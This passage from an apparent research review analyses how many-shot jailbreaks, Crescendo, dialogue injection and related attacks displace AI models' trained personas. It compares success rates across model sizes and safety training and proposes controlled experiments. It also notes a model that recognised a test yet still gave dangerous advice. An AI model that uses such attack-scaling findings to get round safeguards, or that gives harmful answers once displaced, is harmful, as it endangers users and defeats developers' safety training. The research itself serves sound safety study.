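Published safety tests of newer models give little information about the shape of the curve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers single harmful requests, multi-turn conversations and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Its table of contents lists no many-shot test.

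In multi-turn testing, Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A single request corresponds to a dose of zero, so single-request tests can't measure how fast behaviour changes as context grows. Multi-turn tests are better suited to this, but the summary compares models overall and gives no rates by turn, so we can't calculate a half-dose from it.

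Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its chat application's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, in both single-turn and multi-turn conversations. It reports the same for Claude Opus 5, compared with using the model through the API without a system prompt. Both results agree with the earlier finding that warnings help, but neither summary gives the size of the improvement.

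Chen and colleagues report many-shot results for some models newer than Claude 2.0, but not for the leading models of late 2026. With 256 plain examples and no added refusal, the success rate reached 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of HarmBench requests after only 128 examples. The studies used different judges, but the gap suggests that the two newer models have larger half-doses. Their success rates were still rising as Chen and colleagues added examples.

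A lower rate could come from a higher intercept, a lower exponent or both. Telling these apart requires the NLL of harmful replies at several doses, which outsiders can't always get. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google's models out of their comparison because Google did not provide the necessary probabilities.

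## Whether larger models are harder or easier to displace

Model size, like safety training, can affect both how often a model departs from its assistant persona without added context and how quickly that rate rises as context is added. A larger model often refuses a bare harmful request more reliably than a smaller one from the same family, but it also tends to learn more from each example in a prompt, including examples of an assistant misbehaving. Studies that use different amounts of context can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model sizes are easier to displace.

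### Faster learning in larger models

Anil and colleagues ran many-shot prompts on models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and fitted a power law to each. The larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful reply.

This comparison is better controlled than most because all five models came from one family and had gone through reinforcement learning. But Anil and colleagues label the sizes only from "tiny" to "huge", so readers can't calculate how much the exponent grows with, say, a tenfold increase in size. The negative log-likelihoods they plot lie mostly between about 1 and 0.1, which for a one-token answer corresponds to probabilities of 37% to 90%. The comparison therefore mainly covers doses near the half-dose and above, and is little help in judging which size is safest when the prompt contains no examples.

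*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a different kind of attack also succeeded more often on larger models in most of the model families compared, with Llama 3 as the exception.

### Narrow examples and model size

In the experiments by Afonin and colleagues, prompts with 16 examples of bad advice or common falsehoods made some models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Their results allow nine comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same developer.

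| Smaller and larger model | Misaligned answers after bad advice | After common falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% and 21.4% | 15.9% and 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.5% and 9.9% | not tested |
| Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4 | 6.4% and 6.4% | 4.5% and 7.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct and Qwen3 Max | 0.0% and 1.1% | 0.0% and 1.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and Qwen3 Max | 0.0% and 1.1% | 4.5% and 1.3% |

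Afonin and colleagues count one rate as higher than another only if the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. By that rule, the larger model did worse in five comparisons, tied in three and did better in one. They conclude that larger models are typically more susceptible.

The evidence is weaker than the five-to-one count suggests. All five comparisons in which the larger model did worse come from Gemini 3 and Qwen, and Qwen3 Max appears in four of the nine comparisons. The confidence intervals for the Qwen rates of zero have zero width, which is too narrow, because the true rate could still be around 0.6% when none of about 480 answers is misaligned. If the intervals allow for this, the comparison between Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct and Qwen3 Max on falsehoods becomes a tie. The difference is clearest for Gemini 3, where the larger model's rate of misaligned answers was eight or nine percentage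 points higher with both kinds of example.

Google and xAI haven't published the sizes of these models, so "larger" here means the model its developer sells as more capable. The smaller Qwen models have 80 billion parameters, and Qwen3 Max has over a trillion. But this size difference mattered less than how Alibaba trained the two 80-billion-parameter versions. On falsehoods, the version trained to reason before answering had a rate of 4.5% and the ordinary version 0.0%, with Qwen3 Max in between.

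Afonin and colleagues suggest that larger models are more susceptible because they generalise better. A model that generalises well might treat 16 pieces of reckless financial advice as evidence of a reckless speaker, while a weaker one learns only to give bad financial advice. Their data can't test this idea directly, because every comparison in the table uses 16 examples and almost none of the models gave misaligned answers without examples. The comparisons therefore can't show whether larger models start out more likely to give misaligned answers or learn faster from the examples.

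### A law in which size changes only the floor

If larger models always learned faster from examples, the exponent would have to depend on size. Anil and colleagues also found tasks on which it apparently doesn't. They extended the bounded power law to include the number of parameters, written S here:

NLL(n, S) = C₁·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + C₂·(1 + S/S_c)^(−β)

The first part depends only on the number of shots, *n*, and the second, which replaces the floor, K, depends only on model size. This "double scaling law" has six fitted parameters, and the exponent for shots, α, is the same for every model size.

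Under this law, a larger model can still need fewer shots than a smaller one, even if both learn equally fast. Suppose the first part is 3/(1 + n/2) for both models, and the floor is 0.4 for the small model and 0.1 for the large one. For a one-token answer, the half-dose is then about 18 shots for the small model and 8 for the large one.

On logarithmic axes, the larger model would also appear to learn faster. Between 2 and 32 shots, the small model's NLL falls by a factor of 3.3 and the large model's by a factor of 5.8. A power law fitted without a floor would have an average exponent of about 0.43 for the small model and 0.63 for the large one. Some of the difference in exponents within the Claude 2.0 family could therefore come from different floors.

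The law fitted results from an older family of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two ordinary question sets: TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The GSM8K fit covers only 2 to 16 shots. The law failed on psychopathy questions.

This failure matters because only the psychopathy questions measure displacement. On those questions, unlike in mathematics, the examples and safety training pull the model in opposite directions, and the strength of each pull may vary with model size. The double scaling law can't represent this variation because it keeps the gap in NLL between two model sizes the same at any number of examples. It therefore rules out a large model that starts out safer than a small one but is displaced by fewer examples.

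### Tests without a clear trend

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, asked directly and through eleven kinds of attack. The correlation between model size and average success rate was +0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1, which chance could easily produce (adjusted p = 0.51).

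The results for individual attacks vary more than that average suggests. Two attacks that use elaborate written prompts succeeded more often against larger models, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger models understanding complicated instructions better. Their results for the Qwen3 family, which include a larger model added for comparison, show how the order of sizes can reverse. Crescendo is the multi-turn escalation method described earlier.

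| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers to direct requests | Success rate of Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 38.6% |
| 4 billion | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| 14 billion | 20.0% | 45.7% |

The largest model gave harmful answers to 11 fewer of the 70 questions than the smallest when asked directly, but to 11 more under Crescendo. With so few questions, each difference is about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

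The reversal doesn't occur in every family. Direct requests succeeded 18.6% of the time on the 12-billion-parameter StableLM chat model and 75.7% of the time on the 1.6-billion-parameter one. Under Crescendo the rates were 40.0% and 45.7%, so the larger model kept only a small part of its advantage.

In very small models, a low attack success rate can also reflect a lack of ability. MobiLlama, with half a billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 52.9% of direct requests, but Crescendo succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured the relevance of the replies and found that model families like this one often drifted from the user's request. MobiLlama's assistant persona isn't hard to displace in any useful sense, since a direct request often gets a harmful answer.

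Niloy and Rahaman found the opposite trend. Across seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers (correlation −0.64), but with so few models, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.12). The −0.64 figure counts both fully and partly harmful answers. The correlation is about +0.32 when calculated from their published rates for fully harmful answers alone, so even the direction of the trend depends on the definition of harm. Fully harmful answers made up only 0.4% to 8.8% of the total, so this second correlation is unreliable too.

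OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models provide a single comparison at the strong end of the range. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) found the larger model more robust, with an automated attack succeeding on 90% of the test behaviours compared with 100% for the smaller one. The difference is 5 behaviours out of 50, and rates this close to the maximum make it hard to measure how much the two models differ.

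More examples don't always move a large model further from its trained persona. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that one example was enough for the attack to work on large models, while further examples tended to trigger refusals. If the rate of harmful answers rises and then falls, the half-dose alone is a poor summary of how easily a model's persona is displaced.

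### How the curves can cross

Many of these findings are compatible if larger models start out safer but learn faster. The belief model from the earlier discussion of formulas makes this easy to calculate. Without steering, and with α = 0.5, it becomes

log-odds = b + γ√N

where *b* sets the starting probability and γ the effect of the examples. Suppose that a small model has *b* = −4 and γ = 0.5, and a large one has *b* = −6 and γ = 1.

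| Shots | Displaced answers, small model | Displaced answers, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 36 | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 73.1% | 98.2% |

With no examples, the large model gives the displaced answer about a seventh as often as the small one. The two rates are equal at 16 shots, and beyond that the large model's rises faster. Its half-dose is 36 shots, compared with 64 for the small model. An evaluator who tested at only one shot count would therefore conclude that the large model is safer at 4 shots, that the small model is safer at 36, or that size has no effect at 16.

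The half-dose in this formula is (−b/γ)², so a larger model has a smaller half-dose whenever γ grows by a larger factor than −b. In the example, γ doubles while −b increases by only 50%.

More safety training could cancel the difference. If it lowered the large model's *b* to −8, both models would have a half-dose of 64 shots. At −10, the large model's half-dose would be 100 shots, making it harder to displace by the usual measure even though it still learns twice as much from examples. It would give the displaced answer less often than the small model until about 144 shots, where both would give it 88% of the time.

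This account fits several of the results. The experiments on the Claude 2.0 family used enough examples for faster learning to matter. Niloy and Rahaman used single prompts without a long series of examples, closer to the left end of the curve, and their main result leans towards larger models being safer. Wang and colleagues averaged over weak and strong attacks, which could hide opposite trends. The Qwen3 results come closest to showing a crossing within one family, although they compare a direct request with a Crescendo conversation rather than measured amounts of the same material.

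The account is pieced together from studies that used different models and attacks. The GPT-OSS comparison doesn't clearly support it, because the larger model held out slightly better under strong pressure. The formula also can't reproduce the result from Yona and colleagues, because when γ is positive its curves can only rise. It would need another term for the possibility that more examples make the attack easier to recognise.

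### What sets the starting point

A large model's low starting probability may come from its safety training rather than its size. There is some evidence for this in small transformers. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned them, the priors shifted abruptly, and the shift came later in larger models.

The models ranged from about 8 million to 114 million parameters, although the smallest ones didn't learn from examples in the prompt. Arora and colleagues pretrained every model with the same computing budget, so the larger ones made fewer passes through the data, from 27 for the 3-layer model down to 5 for the 16-layer model. The same amount of fine-tuning was therefore a larger share of a larger model's total training, yet it shifted the larger model's prior less.

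If this carried over to chat models, a larger model given the same amount of safety training as a smaller one would start with a higher probability of displaced answers, or the training would at least reduce that probability less. In the crossing example, this would raise the large model's *b* and remove its advantage at small doses. With *b* = −4 and γ = 1, its half-dose would be only 16 shots.

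The StableLM and Qwen3 results suggest the opposite pattern in practice, since the larger models gave harmful answers to fewer direct requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb safety constraints more effectively. But developers don't necessarily give every model in a family the same safety training. The experiment on small transformers also used random text, which is very different from teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

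### Other differences between small and large models

Training can affect the results more than size does. Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, and their average harmful-response rates ranged from 25.7% to 58.8%. A 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM model averaged 41.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 60.5% after a further stage of direct preference optimisation. Differences this large between models of the same size could easily hide an effect of size or make one appear where none exists.

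Training may also explain why Llama 3 was an exception. The larger Llama 3 model's training data ran to December 2023 and the smaller one's to March 2023, and Meng and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have received newer safety data. If so, the two models don't meet the assumption, on which the size comparison depends, that models within a family share the same safety training.

Differences in context length also complicate the comparison. When Arora and colleagues filled each model's context window with examples, many models performed worse near the end, so they discarded the last tenth of the window. Without that correction, a small model with a short window could stop following the pattern because it handled the long prompt badly, and its curve would look like resistance or slower learning. Comparing models at the same number of shots may also fill most of one model's window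 but only a small part of another's.

The judge can also change the apparent ranking of models. In the study by Niloy and Rahaman, a program that searched for refusal phrases gave Llama 3.1 8B a harmful-response rate of 40.8%, making it the least safe of the seven models. A language-model judge gave it 18.4%, making it the second safest. Much of the gap came from a typographical error in the program, which recognised straight apostrophes but not curly ones. It counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's 250 answers as harmful because their refusals used curly apostrophes.

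Both judges still give almost the same correlation with size; the rates from the phrase search imply about −0.63. But a correlation across seven models can stay the same while individual models change rank, so this agreement is weak evidence that either judge is right.

Larger models may also be better at recognising that they are being tested. This could make them look harder to displace if recognition leads them to refuse, as it may have done when Yona and colleagues added examples, or easier to displace if it leads them to comply. In the scuba-diving case from Afonin and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning also described the prompt as a test of its ability to endorse misinformation, and the model still gave the dangerous answer. This single example doesn't show that larger models react this way more often than smaller ones.

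### Separating size from training

In a controlled experiment, researchers would train models of perhaps five sizes on the same text, all with the same context window. They would then make three versions of each model, using small, medium and large amounts of the same safety data. This would produce 15 models in which size and the amount of safety training vary independently.

Each model would receive a prompt with no examples and the same many-shot prompts, with the number of examples doubling from 1 to 256. To avoid relying on a judge, the researchers would read the probabilities of short answers directly, as in the personality experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They could then estimate each model's starting log-odds, *b*, and the effect of examples, γ. Prompts with neutral filler of the same length would show how much of the change came from length alone.

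Another control would help explain any difference in γ between larger and smaller models. The models could be tested on a harmless pattern that they can learn only from examples, such as an invented rule for sorting strings of digits. If γ grew with size by the same factor on this task as on the personality questions, larger models would just be better at learning from context in general. If it grew faster on the personality questions, something about personas would be responsible.

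The other control is a harmless replacement character, such as an assistant that answers in an old-fashioned style. A model is unlikely to treat examples of that style as an attack. If a large model adopted the harmless character more and more as examples were added, but adopted a malevolent one less once there were many examples, a likely cause would be that it recognized the malevolent examples as an attack.

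Comparing the three amounts of safety data would show whether more training can offset the effect of size. If more data lowered *b* but left γ unchanged, a developer could estimate how much extra training a larger model needs to keep the same half-dose. In the crossing example, the larger model would need enough extra training to lower *b* from −6 to −8. If γ kept doubling with each step up in size, *b* would also have to double each time, to −16 and then −32.
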